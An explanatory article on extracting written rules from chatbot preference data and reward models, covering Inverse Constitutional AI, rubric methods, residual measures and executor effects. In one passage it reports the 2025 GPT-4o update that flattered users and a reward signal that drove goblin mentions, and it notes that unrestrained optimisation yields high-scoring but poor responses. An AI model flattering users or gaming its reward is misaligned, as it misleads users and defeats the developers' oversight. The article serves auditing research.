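# What extracted rules leave unexplained in reward models and preference data

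## Background: preference data, reward models and extracted rules

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human choices. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many thousands of these judgements to predict which response people will prefer, and then scores the chatbot's output during further training. Neither the stored choices nor the reward model includes an explanation of what people were rewarding. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to provide one by extracting a short list of rules in ordinary language, such as "select the more polite output", and counting how many of the choices the list reproduces, which is never all of them.

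### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label showing which one somebody preferred. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset whose annotators also wrote down their reasons. The prompt is the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In the first response, the chatbot apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The annotator preferred the second response, which is longer. In it, the chatbot opens with boilerplate about respectful conversation, says it does not understand the words "flurk" and "glooben", and asks for more context.

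The annotator's written reasons are about tone: the first response came across as "a little snarky", and the request for English seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the label might guess instead that the annotator liked detail. Most preference datasets record which response the annotator chose but not why, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, so any method that turns labels into rules has to guess the reason. Bell and colleagues argue that a single label fits several unrelated or even conflicting guesses.

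The datasets differ in who made the choices. Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) collects votes from members of the public, who type their own prompts and compare the answers of two models. PRISM holds 8,011 conversations, many on controversial topics, with 1,396 people from varied backgrounds. AlpacaEval has a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four human annotators. UltraFeedback, which has nearly 64,000 pairs in its common form, uses scores from GPT-4 instead of human judgments.

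### From pairs to scores, and from scores to a chatbot

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the outcome of pairwise contests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the derivation. Each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

P(i ≻ j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

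If one writes each strength as pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), the score rᵢ can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

P(i ≻ j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. For a chatbot the items are two responses to a prompt x, and the score of a response y is r_θ(x, y), the output of a neural network with weights θ. Developers typically take an existing language model and attach a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number. They then adjust θ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

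loss = −log σ( r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r) ),

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response leads by one point. The model then gives it a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, its chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A score of 4 on its own is therefore neither high nor low. The formula also includes noise. Even if all the scores were correct, a response that scored one point higher than another would lose about a quarter of the time, and no summary of the scores could predict which times.

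Once the reward model exists, the chatbot learns from it. The chatbot writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In Lambert's account the algorithm looks for the chatbot π that maximises

E[ r_θ(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

The first term is the average score of the responses π produces. In the second, π_ref is the chatbot as it was before this stage, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new chatbot's distribution of responses has drifted from the old one. The number β controls how strongly drift is penalised. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and optimising against it without restriction will produce responses that score well without being good. Some newer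 methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly, which leaves only the dataset to explain.

### Why anyone wants the rules in writing

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) observes that a reward model can predict which of two responses a judge will prefer but doesn't explain why. This limitation had practical consequences in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes this partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The standard evaluations had looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI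 withdrew the update within days.

In a later case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often from one release to the next. *Where the goblins came from* describes how OpenAI staff compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward signal intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave the outputs with those words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. In both cases, people noticed odd behaviour and then traced it to the signal behind it. A readable list of what the signal favoured might have let them predict the behaviour.

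Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) list this kind of audit first among the uses they propose in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the paper that introduced the field's best-known method. They generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand the ones that looked like biases, and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. One rule, which few developers would choose to train on, was "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to nearly all of the Chatbot Arena and PRISM pairs and matched the preferred response in about 57% of those, a modest edge.

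The other uses depend on people being able to edit a list of rules. A developer who dislikes a rule can delete it and have a language model label new pairs using the remaining rules. Making the same change to a neural network's weights is far harder. A user with only a dozen recorded choices can have a personal list.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

The name turns around an earlier method. In Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a language model judges responses by them. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgements and look for the principles. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, calls the result a constitution and other papers speak of a rubric; "rule set" covers both. The objective is to find the rule set c that solves

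maximise agreement( p_o, p_M(c) ) subject to |c| ≤ n.

Here p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes on the same pairs when given c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and n is the maximum number of rules allowed. Because the objective uses M's choices, the score depends on M as well as on the rules.

Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences. The algorithm takes a shortcut in five steps:

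1. Generate. A language model sees one pair at a time, with its label, and proposes rules that would explain the choice. By default it does so under two different prompts, with several rules from each, so that the pool contains specific and general rules, and rules against something as well as for it.

2. Cluster. The pool is full of near-duplicates. The algorithm converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning close together, and groups the candidates with the standard k-means method.

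3. Subsample. It draws one candidate at random from each cluster and discards the others.

4. Test. A language model goes back over the pairs and casts a vote for each surviving candidate: first response, second response, or not relevant. The algorithm compares these votes with the original labels and counts how often each candidate was right, wrong or silent.

5. Filter. Candidates that do not help go out, and so do those relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. The algorithm ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

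The last step largely determines what kind of rule survives. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, a rule that applies to 600 and is right on 360 has a net score of 120, because the 240 it gets wrong are subtracted. A rule that applies to 110 pairs and is always right has a net score of 110, so it ranks lower. A perfect rule that applies to only 90 pairs falls below the threshold and is dropped before the ranking. A rule about goblins would presumably have been dropped too. Findeis and colleagues had a sensible reason for the threshold, which was to avoid over-specific rules that do not generalise, but it favours rules that apply often over accurate rules that apply rarely.

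Testing also doesn't reliably reject a bad guess from the first step. The rule "Prefer the more detailed response" is the wrong explanation of the flurk-and-glooben pair, but it would probably pass because longer responses win more often than not in several datasets.

The ranking also evaluates each rule separately, although the objective applies to the whole list, so two rules that are right on the same pairs can both be selected. The original paper offers an optional second round of clustering to reduce this redundancy. Clifford and colleagues' later version goes further by adding rules one at a time, each time choosing the rule that most improves the whole list's accuracy on the training pairs.

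There is decent evidence that the procedure can recover rules planted in the data. Findeis and colleagues built a dataset of 30 pairs from three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. They built two more from ordinary virtues such as truthfulness and politeness, one with the labels reversed. The extracted lists often came close to the planted rules. When they removed parts of the algorithm in turn, removing testing and filtering reduced performance the most, and did so on every dataset. Rules extracted from real annotators' preferences are harder to check because nobody knows the true rules.

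*Feedback Forensics* (2025), by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, turned the same pipeline into an auditing tool. Users can check a dataset for a fixed list of personality traits or for traits that the algorithm proposes. In general Chatbot Arena data, voters most favored structured formatting and verbosity, and most disfavored concision.

### Other ways of extracting rules

A second family of methods starts with embeddings and describes them in words later. Movva and colleagues convert both responses in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference as a combination of a few features from a fixed set. The set has 32 features per dataset, and an average pair uses four of them. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and names it, for example "uses emojis". A second model then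 applies the name to new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with the feature's actual values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's odds of winning, controlling for the difference in length. On LMArena, for instance, Markdown formatting raises a response's win rate by 19 percentage points. Only the regression uses the preference labels, so the method can also list differences between responses that the annotators did not care about. Because the regression gives every feature a weight, a language model has less to interpret than it would with a list of rules alone.

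The third family produces rubrics, which are checklists for a language model that acts as judge. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) present Auto-Rubric, in which a language model proposes criteria for a single pair, checks whether a judge using them picks the right response, and revises them if it does not. A compression step then selects a small set of criteria whose embeddings spread as widely as possible, and stops when another criterion would add little. The process settled after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria under five headings. Because the compression step keeps the criteria that differ most in meaning, an unusual criterion has a better chance than in Inverse Constitutional AI, which keeps the rules that win the most votes. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) ask a reasoning model to justify 256 preferences step by step, extract rule-like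 statements from the reasoning, and merge them down to 1–2% of the original number. During training, the share of rules that a response satisfies is added to the ordinary reward model's score as an extra reward. *RightDiff* (2026) first identifies the differences between two responses and then derives its criteria from them.

All of these methods explain labels, whether a person or a model supplied them. Explaining the reward model itself allows experiments that a fixed dataset does not. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to propose behaviours that might account for a gap between two scores. They then rewrite the lower-scoring response to add the behaviour, rewrite the higher-scoring one to remove it, and score both again with the reward model. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. Passing is better evidence of cause than a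 correlation with labels, provided the rewrites change little else. The test is also demanding, as fewer than half of the proposals passed in both directions even after training.

### What the compression gives up

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that Inverse Constitutional AI finds rules that correlate with annotators' choices, without establishing that the annotators used them. Some of the lists extracted from AlpacaEval include a preference for verbose or redundant responses, which the researchers doubt anyone consciously followed. They also call the compression "lossy", since a few principles simplify whatever people were doing when they chose, and some choices may be impossible to recover from any simple list. They suggest that a black-box reward model may be better where accuracy is critical.

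They add that several rule sets may explain the same data equally well, an example of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Clifford and colleagues later found that different ways of discovering rules can yield lists that reproduce the choices about equally well but differ substantially in content. Two such lists may fail on different pairs, so whether a choice is unexplained depends on which list is used.

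## Defining the residual and measuring the held-out gap

The residual is what a rule set, applied by a particular executor, fails to predict about a particular target on a particular set of pairs. Changing any of these four can change the percentage, so a claim that some rules "leave 34% of preferences unexplained" is incomplete without all four.

Extracted rules can be fitted to either the human labels or the reward model's scores. The labels are the target for auditing a dataset for bias, but the scores are usually better for predicting what a chatbot will learn, because the labels affect the chatbot only through those scores.

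The rule text is the exact wording of the rules. Clifford and colleagues dropped weak candidate rules early and rewrote borderline ones after checking where each succeeded and failed. When a language model applied the rules, average agreement with held-out labels rose from 64.5% to 65.5% across 18 combinations of dataset and model. This one-point gain is smaller than the margin of error on each figure, which is about two points.

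The executor is whatever uses the list of rules to make a decision, and two executors can make different decisions from the same list. Clifford and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as a property of the rules and the executor together.

The choice of pairs matters partly because some are easier to predict than others. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran Inverse Constitutional AI on UltraFeedback pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the extracted rules matched 71.2% of the held-out labels. On unfiltered pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where the two responses often differ only subtly, the figure was 60.7%. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but comparing such figures requires knowing how the pairs were chosen.

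The choice of pairs also matters because researchers select rules to fit some of them. In one test, Clifford and colleagues predicted each label by majority vote among the rules, having selected the rules that did best under this vote on the training pairs. The resulting lists matched 69.5% of the training labels but only 60.7% of the labels on held-out pairs. Only the held-out figure estimates how well the rules will do on new pairs.

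### Three disagreement rates

Take n held-out pairs. For pair i, let hᵢ be the response that the human chose, mᵢ the response with the higher reward-model score, and eᵢ the response that the executor picks using the rules. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

label residual = (1/n) Σ 1[eᵢ ≠ hᵢ]

model residual = (1/n) Σ 1[eᵢ ≠ mᵢ]

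reward model's error = (1/n) Σ 1[mᵢ ≠ hᵢ].

Held-out agreement is one minus the residual against the same target. The reward model's error on the human labels does not depend on the rules, but it helps in interpreting the label residual. Rules that reproduced all of the reward model's choices would have a model residual of zero, but their label residual would equal the reward model's error.

These formulas assume that the executor always picks a response, but a rule may not apply to a pair, and a majority vote can tie. For AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues prompt the language model to choose at random when no rule applies, which keeps every pair in the count. Other researchers leave out the undecided pairs, which can change the measured accuracy a lot. Suppose a rule applies to 20% of pairs and is right on 80% of those. Its accuracy is 80% if the undecided pairs are left out and 56% if coin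 flips settle them.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers test a rule set and a reward model on the same 1,000 held-out pairs. The rules agree with the human label on 660 pairs, the reward model agrees with the human label on 760, and the rules agree with the reward model on 720. The label residual is then 34%, the reward model's error is 24%, and the model residual is 28%.

These three counts determine the full table. We write *a* for the number of pairs on which all three agree. At least one of the two predictors is right on 660 + 760 − *a* pairs, so both are wrong on the remaining 1,000 − (1,420 − *a*) = *a* − 420. Each pair has only two responses, so when both predictors are wrong, they have picked the same one and match. The 720 matches are therefore *a* + (*a* − 420), which gives *a* = 570. The other cells follow by subtraction.

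| | Reward model matches label | Reward model misses label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules match label | 570 | 90 | 660 |
| Rules miss label | 190 | 150 | 340 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The reward model is ten points more accurate than the rules, a difference of 100 pairs, but the two choose differently on 280 pairs. The reward model is right on 190 of these and the rules are right on the other 90. The accuracy gap is only the difference between those two counts, so it understates how often the rules fail to reproduce the reward model's choices. The two could be equally accurate and still disagree on hundreds of pairs.

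The 190 pairs that only the reward model gets right are the best place to look for a missing rule, since a model working from the same text did predict those labels. On the 90 pairs that only the rules get right, either the reward model made a mistake or the label is noisy. An auditor should read those as well, because training will push the chatbot towards the reward model's choice on them. The 150 pairs that both get wrong are less promising because many may have noisy labels, though the rules and the reward model could also be missing the same pattern. Searching for missing rules among all 340 pairs that the rules get wrong would put 44% of the effort into these 150 pairs and leave out the 90.

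Researchers often publish only the two accuracies, which are not enough to fill in the table. With 660 and 760 matches, the rules and the reward model could differ on as few as 100 pairs or as many as 580. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on about 417. The example has only 280 disagreements, so these rules agree with the reward model more often than the two accuracies alone would imply. A team that has already run both on the same pairs can count the disagreements with almost no extra work.

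### Differences in scores

Counting disagreements treats a near-tie and a clear win alike. A finer measure uses the strength of each preference. Let pᵢ be the probability, according to the reward model, that the first response in pair i wins. This is σ of the difference between the two scores. Let qᵢ be the same probability according to the rules and executor. A language model can supply one directly, and so can a regression over the rules' votes. If hᵢ now stands for 1 when the human chose the first response and 0 when they chose the second, the quantities for a single pair are

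label residual = hᵢ − qᵢ

model residual = pᵢ − qᵢ

reward model's error = hᵢ − pᵢ.

In this form the label residual is the sum of the other two. Suppose the human chose the first response, the reward model gave it a probability of 0.73 and the rules gave it 0.60. The label residual of 0.40 consists of 0.27 from the reward model's error and 0.13 from the model residual. Disagreement rates do not add up this way. In the worked example the other two rates, 24% and 28%, sum to 52%, but the label residual is 34%, because the 90 pairs on which the rules correct the reward model count towards both of those rates but not towards the label residual. Over many pairs researchers average the squares or absolute values of the differences, since positive and negative differences would otherwise cancel.

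One can also compute the model residual from raw scores as dᵢ − gᵢ, where dᵢ is the difference between the reward model's two scores and gᵢ is the difference between the two rule scores. This requires putting the rule scores on the reward model's scale. AutoRule's rule score is a share between 0 and 1, so Wang and Xiong multiplied it by 10 and subtracted 7.5 to bring it into the range of their reward model. The 7.5 cancels out in gᵢ, but a different multiplier would change the residuals.

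Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, avoid the problem by comparing probabilities. They describe ARGO, a method developed at OpenAI to extract a rubric from a reward model instead of from human labels. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a separate judge model applies each one to pairs that the reward model has scored. Reinforcement learning then makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics that bring the judge close to the reward model, and notes on earlier attempts go into the writer's next prompt. The goal is to minimise the average over pairs of

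KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here between two predictions about a single pair. If the reward model gives the first response a probability of 0.55 and the rules give it 0.45, they rank different responses higher, but the divergence is only 0.02. If the reward model gives it 0.99 and the rules 0.55, they rank the same response higher, but the divergence is 0.54. A count of disagreements would include only the first pair, although the rules miss far more of the reward model's preference in the second.

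Sodhi and colleagues report their results as held-out agreement. Rubrics optimised against a reward model trained on ordinary users' choices reached about 76%, so the model residual was about 24% even after a long search for the best wording. Rubrics optimised against the users' raw labels reached about 64%. The researchers suggest that the reward model offers a cleaner signal because it smooths over noise in human choices. This may well be right, but they do not say clearly whether the 64% is agreement with the users' labels or with the reward model. If it is agreement with the labels, the two figures measure different things, and part of the 12-point gap arises because the labels are harder to predict. If it is agreement with the reward model, the gap shows that optimising against the model's choices produced better rubrics.

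### Held-out agreement in Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis and colleagues took the human labels as their target. They first tested lists of five extracted rules on their three planted-rule datasets, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and averaging over six runs. On the preferences for cats, green and lemon, the model matched 87% of the labels with the rules and 38% without them. On the reversed virtues, it matched 84% with the rules and none without them. On the ordinary virtues, agreement fell slightly, from 100% without the rules to 92% with them.

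The researchers extracted and tested the rules on the same 30 pairs, so these are not held-out figures. They present the results as a proof of concept. For comparison, they fine-tuned PairRM, a reward model with 400 million parameters, on the same pairs. It scored 100% on all three sets, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on new pairs.

The AlpacaEval experiments kept training and test pairs separate. In each of six runs, the researchers used 65 pairs for extraction and 65 others for testing. Each pair's label was the majority choice of four annotators, with ties broken at random. GPT-4o wrote the rules, and both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo applied them. A second version flipped every label, so the rules had to describe a preference for the response people had rejected. The researchers later repeated the flipped version on all 648 pairs, with 324 for extraction and 324 for testing.

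| Labels | Test pairs | Executor | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | GPT-4o | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Original | 65 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.4% | 64.9% |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-4o | 66.4% | 26.9% |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.5% | 35.9% |
| Flipped | 324 | GPT-4o | 61.5% | 33.8% |
| Flipped | 324 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.2% | 45.8% |

The test has only 65 pairs, so its agreement rates are imprecise. If the true agreement rate is p, the standard error of an estimate from n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4o with rules on the original labels, this is √(0.685 × 0.315 / 65), or about 6 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 80%. The four-point drop from using the rules amounts to fewer than three pairs and could easily be chance. The flipped result is much less likely to be chance, since its gain of 39.5 points amounts to about 26 pairs.

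The variation between runs understates this uncertainty. Without rules, GPT-4o matched between 46 and 48 of the 65 original labels in each of the six runs. Six independent samples of 65 pairs would normally vary several times as much, so the runs probably shared most of their test pairs, even though Findeis and colleagues describe a random selection for each. If so, averaging over runs reduces the randomness from the language model's answers but not from the choice of test pairs.

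The large run has 324 test pairs, which brings the standard error under 3 points, so it is the paper's best evidence that extracted rules carry over to new pairs. GPT-4o matched 61% of the flipped labels with the rules and 34% without them. PairRM, a reward model fine-tuned on the same pairs, adapted less well, matching 38% of the flipped labels in the small experiment and 50% in the large one. Findeis and colleagues expect that a reward model trained on far more data might outperform the rules.

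### Agreement without any rules

On the original labels, GPT-4o did at least as well with no rules. Its developers had already trained it on human preferences that probably resemble those in AlpacaEval, so a list of rules that added no information could still appear to explain about 70% of the choices. Findeis and colleagues expected no improvement on the original labels, and they consider agreement most informative when the preferences are unrelated or opposed to the language model's own.

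The fair measure of what a list adds to its executor is the gain, which is held-out agreement with the rules minus agreement without them. Completeness divides an improvement of this kind by the largest improvement achievable. On the original AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o's gain was −4 points. The rules may still be accurate, since a list can describe people's preferences correctly and add nothing if the executor already shares them. But in that case, evidence of the list's accuracy has to come from something other than the agreement score.

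Flipping the labels removes the executor's head start, but reversing GPT-4o's answers without rules would then match 72% of the flipped labels in the small experiment and 66% in the large one, which beats the extracted rules both times. Findeis and colleagues suggest that rules may work in this setting because a few that run against the model's usual judgement bring out an "opposite persona", which then picks the worse response even on pairs that no rule covers. One of their best lists for the flipped labels included a rule to select the response with "incorrect or nonsensical logic", which a model could take as a hint to prefer bad answers in general. The large gain therefore shows that the list moved the model toward the flipped labels, but the individual rules may explain fewer pairs than the score suggests.

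Henneking and Beger used a different control. They gave the judge a list of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and compared its agreement under those rules with its agreement under the extracted rules.

| Test pairs | Extracted rules | Irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs in which GPT-4o had rewritten one response to follow a known principle | 92.0% | 62.5% |
| 500 UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different ratings | 71.2% | 47.0% |
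| 500 unfiltered harmlessness pairs | 60.7% | 56.6% |

The rewritten pairs show how strong the judge's own preferences can be. When given rules about cats, which have no bearing on whether a response is harmful, the judge still matched well over half of the labels. Henneking and Beger suspect that it avoided the harmful responses despite an instruction to judge only by the rules. On the unfiltered pairs, which are closest to ordinary preference data, the extracted rules scored only four points higher than irrelevant ones. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so this advantage is uncertain. The researchers' two improved versions of the algorithm changed the score on those pairs by no more than 0.1 points.

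Rules extracted from someone else's choices make a more demanding control, because they still describe preferences between responses. Findeis and colleagues tested this with two groups of PRISM participants. On 30 choices from one group, GPT-4o's agreement was 77% with that group's rules, 58% with no rules and 50% with the other group's rules. They ran the same test on two Chatbot Arena users. For the user with 12 recorded choices, personal rules raised agreement from 83% to 93%, or about one extra choice. Neither comparison used held-out pairs, so some of the gain may come from rules that fit only the choices they were extracted from.

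### Comparisons with trained reward models

Some researchers present short rule sets as rivals to trained reward models. Xie and colleagues extracted rubrics from 70 preference pairs and gave them to Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. A Skywork reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that "alignment signals are highly compressible".

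Both percentages are accuracies, like the 66% and 76% in the worked example, measured here against the benchmark's labels. They do not show that the rubrics explain what the Skywork model rewards, because a rubric-guided judge and a reward model with these scores could have given different answers on anywhere from 3% to 41% of the test items.

Without any rubric, Qwen3-8B was already almost level with the Skywork model, averaging 81.8% across four benchmarks against 82.0%. The rubrics raised its average to 84.6%, and rules from Inverse Constitutional AI raised it to 84.5%. The rubrics' gain was larger on RewardBench 2 alone, at 6.5 points, and is worth taking seriously because the judge had the same number of attempts with and without them. But most of the performance came from Qwen3-8B itself, and comparing 70 pairs with 26 million leaves out the data that had already made it a good judge.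 When Xie and colleagues gave the rubrics to Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model of the same size, it scored only 45.4% on RewardBench 2, up from 43.8%.

The best trained reward model in the comparison, another Skywork model built on Llama, is also well ahead, with an average of 90.9%. No rubric-guided judge reached that, including Qwen3-235B, which averaged 89.3% and is about thirty times larger than the 8-billion-parameter judge. Xie and colleagues also checked each of their five rubric headings on held-out pairs. Each heading alone favoured the right response on 59% to 68% of the pairs where it separated the two responses, which is useful but far below the benchmark scores.

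A newer paper, *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar claim with a different kind of rubric. It trained a model on 3,000 examples to write criteria for each new prompt. An untuned 8-billion-parameter judge using those criteria averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 81.4% for the best conventional reward model the paper lists. The target was again the benchmark labels. This is a strong result for judging answers, but it has less bearing on the residual because the criteria change from prompt to prompt, so there is no short fixed list that summarizes the data.

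Unlike these systems, AutoRule uses its rule score to supplement the reward model, not replace it. Wang and Xiong tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, the chatbot trained with the rules won 21.6% of comparisons, and the best chatbot trained on the reward model alone won 16.8%. That 28.6% relative improvement is their best-known figure. Some of it depended on choices other than the extracted rules. Wang and Xiong told the model that checks the rules to pass a response only if it was also concise, and they multiplied the rule score by 10. Without the multiplication, or without either choice, the win rate was between 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the best baseline.

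Wang and Xiong measured how well individual rules agree with preferences on 1,024 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. For each rule, they counted only the pairs it separates. The results help in choosing between rules, but they cannot be used to calculate a residual for the whole list, against either the labels or the reward model.

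## The part supplied by the model that applies the rules

An extracted list of rules usually doesn't specify when a rule applies, which rule takes priority when two conflict, or what to do if none fits. Even a complete record of how often each rule is right therefore doesn't determine what the whole list predicts. A language model applying the rules has to settle these questions before it can pick a response. It does so with preferences it acquired in its own training, and any labels it gets right that way count towards the rules' score. As a result, the measured residual can be smaller than what the written rules leave unexplained, or larger if the model's preferences conflict with the annotators'.

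### One pair, two decisions

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. A user asks, "How can I get to campus?" Response A offers walking or the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria: name two travel options, mention the cost, select one option, and use at most 12 words. Response A meets the first two and Response B meets the last two. If the first two criteria are weighted 35% each and the last two 15% each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric doesn't specify weights, so it doesn't determine which response wins.

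Without the word limit, three rules remain. A majority vote picks A, two to one. A priority vote uses only the first rule on the list that applies, so it picks B if "select one option" is at the top. If the annotator preferred B, the pair belongs to the residual under the majority vote but not under the priority vote, even though the rules are worded identically.

Principles conflict fairly often. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o apply 21 general principles, one at a time, to two datasets of human safety preferences. At least two principles favoured different responses in 15–20% of the response pairs. In the rest, all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

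Buyl and colleagues then inferred how each judge ranked the principles from the side it took in these conflicts. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, two reward models trained on the human labels ranked 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human annotators. The figure was 35% for GPT-4o and 53% for DeepSeek-V3, the latter about what a random ranking would give. The standard errors are around five percentage points, and GPT-4o also supplied the judgements on each principle. But a language model that applies extracted rules may well settle conflicts differently from the people whose choices the rules are meant to explain.

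### Comparing executors on the same rules

Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters in a process with three roles. A discoverer proposes rules from labelled pairs. An annotator applies each rule to each pair, and either votes for one response or marks the rule as not applicable. An executor makes the final decision. A rule's coverage is the share of pairs on which the annotator votes, and its accuracy is the share of those votes that match the label. Inter-executor agreement is the share of pairs on which two executors, given the same rules, pick the same response.

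The researchers ran the procedure on three datasets, PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, with each of six language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each of the 18 combinations produced a list of 30 rules, which they tested on 128 held-out pairs for AlpacaEval and 400 for each of the other two datasets.

The language-model executor saw the prompt, both responses and the rules. It had to choose which response was "better overall" based on the rules, and answer A or B. Its instructions gave no guidance on conflicts between rules, and it could not answer that the rules left the choice undecided. The other four executors saw only the annotator's votes. They were the majority vote, the priority vote, a decision tree and LightGBM, a standard program that adds up the outputs of many small trees. The table gives average agreement with the held-out human labels, with margins of error of two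 to three points. ICAI+ is the researchers' refined version of Inverse Constitutional AI.

| Executor | Original method | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original method, the language model was 3.8 points more accurate than the majority vote, but the two agreed on only 73.4% of the pairs and differed on the other 26.6%. By the arithmetic in the previous section's worked example, the language model alone was right on 15.2% of all pairs, and the majority vote alone on 11.4%. The model's unwritten contribution therefore changed more than a quarter of the decisions, and about 57% of those changes were right.

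Some of these differences probably arise because the rules gave little guidance on many pairs. Under the original method, the average rule applied to about 17% of held-out pairs, so 30 rules produced about five votes per pair, and many pairs must have had fewer. The majority vote settled ties arbitrarily by choosing the first response, while the language model could still read both responses and choose the one it judged better.

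### What ICAI+ changed

ICAI+ drops weak candidate rules early and rewrites borderline ones to correct their errors, so many of the resulting rules include exceptions. One rule favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Exceptions like this specify decisions that the executor would otherwise have made.

The rules also became broader. The average ICAI+ rule applied to about half of the held-out pairs, which gives around 15 votes per pair, so ties and empty votes should have been much rarer. This may explain much of the majority vote's improvement.

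Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, though the size of the increase is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about four points. The two executors' accuracies were within a point of each other. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a transparent executor need not be less accurate, which would help auditors. However, the two executors are not interchangeable, since they still differed on 21.6% of pairs and each was right on about half of those.

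### Why a small decision tree cannot count votes

The decision tree did worst with both sets of rules. Clifford and colleagues explain this by the number of branches a tree needs to count votes, rather than by the lack of a simple pattern in people's choices. A decision tree reads one vote at a time and branches according to the result, until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, that gives the answer. If there are three rules and all of them vote, the tree can stop after two votes if they agree, and otherwise has to read the third. With 29 rules, it cannot stop until it has found 15 votes for the same response, because the unread votes could still reverse the result. The tree has to branch at each of those steps, so the number of leaves grows very rapidly as rules are added.

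The researchers prove a lower bound for any odd number of rules d. A leaf that answers "A" must come after at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A. At most (d − 1)/2 votes are then still unread, and since each could go either way, the leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) patterns of votes. Response A wins in half of all possible patterns, which is 2^(d−1). Dividing the second number by the first shows that the tree needs at least

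2^((d−1)/2) leaves.

For 29 rules, that is 16,384. A priority vote over 30 rules needs only 61, two for each rule and one for the case where no rule applies.

Researchers keep trees small to make them readable and to avoid overfitting. A small tree can represent a priority list but not a count, and the learned trees behaved like priority lists. With ICAI+ rules, they matched the priority vote on 95.5% of pairs. The trees' low scores are therefore weak evidence about how people choose.

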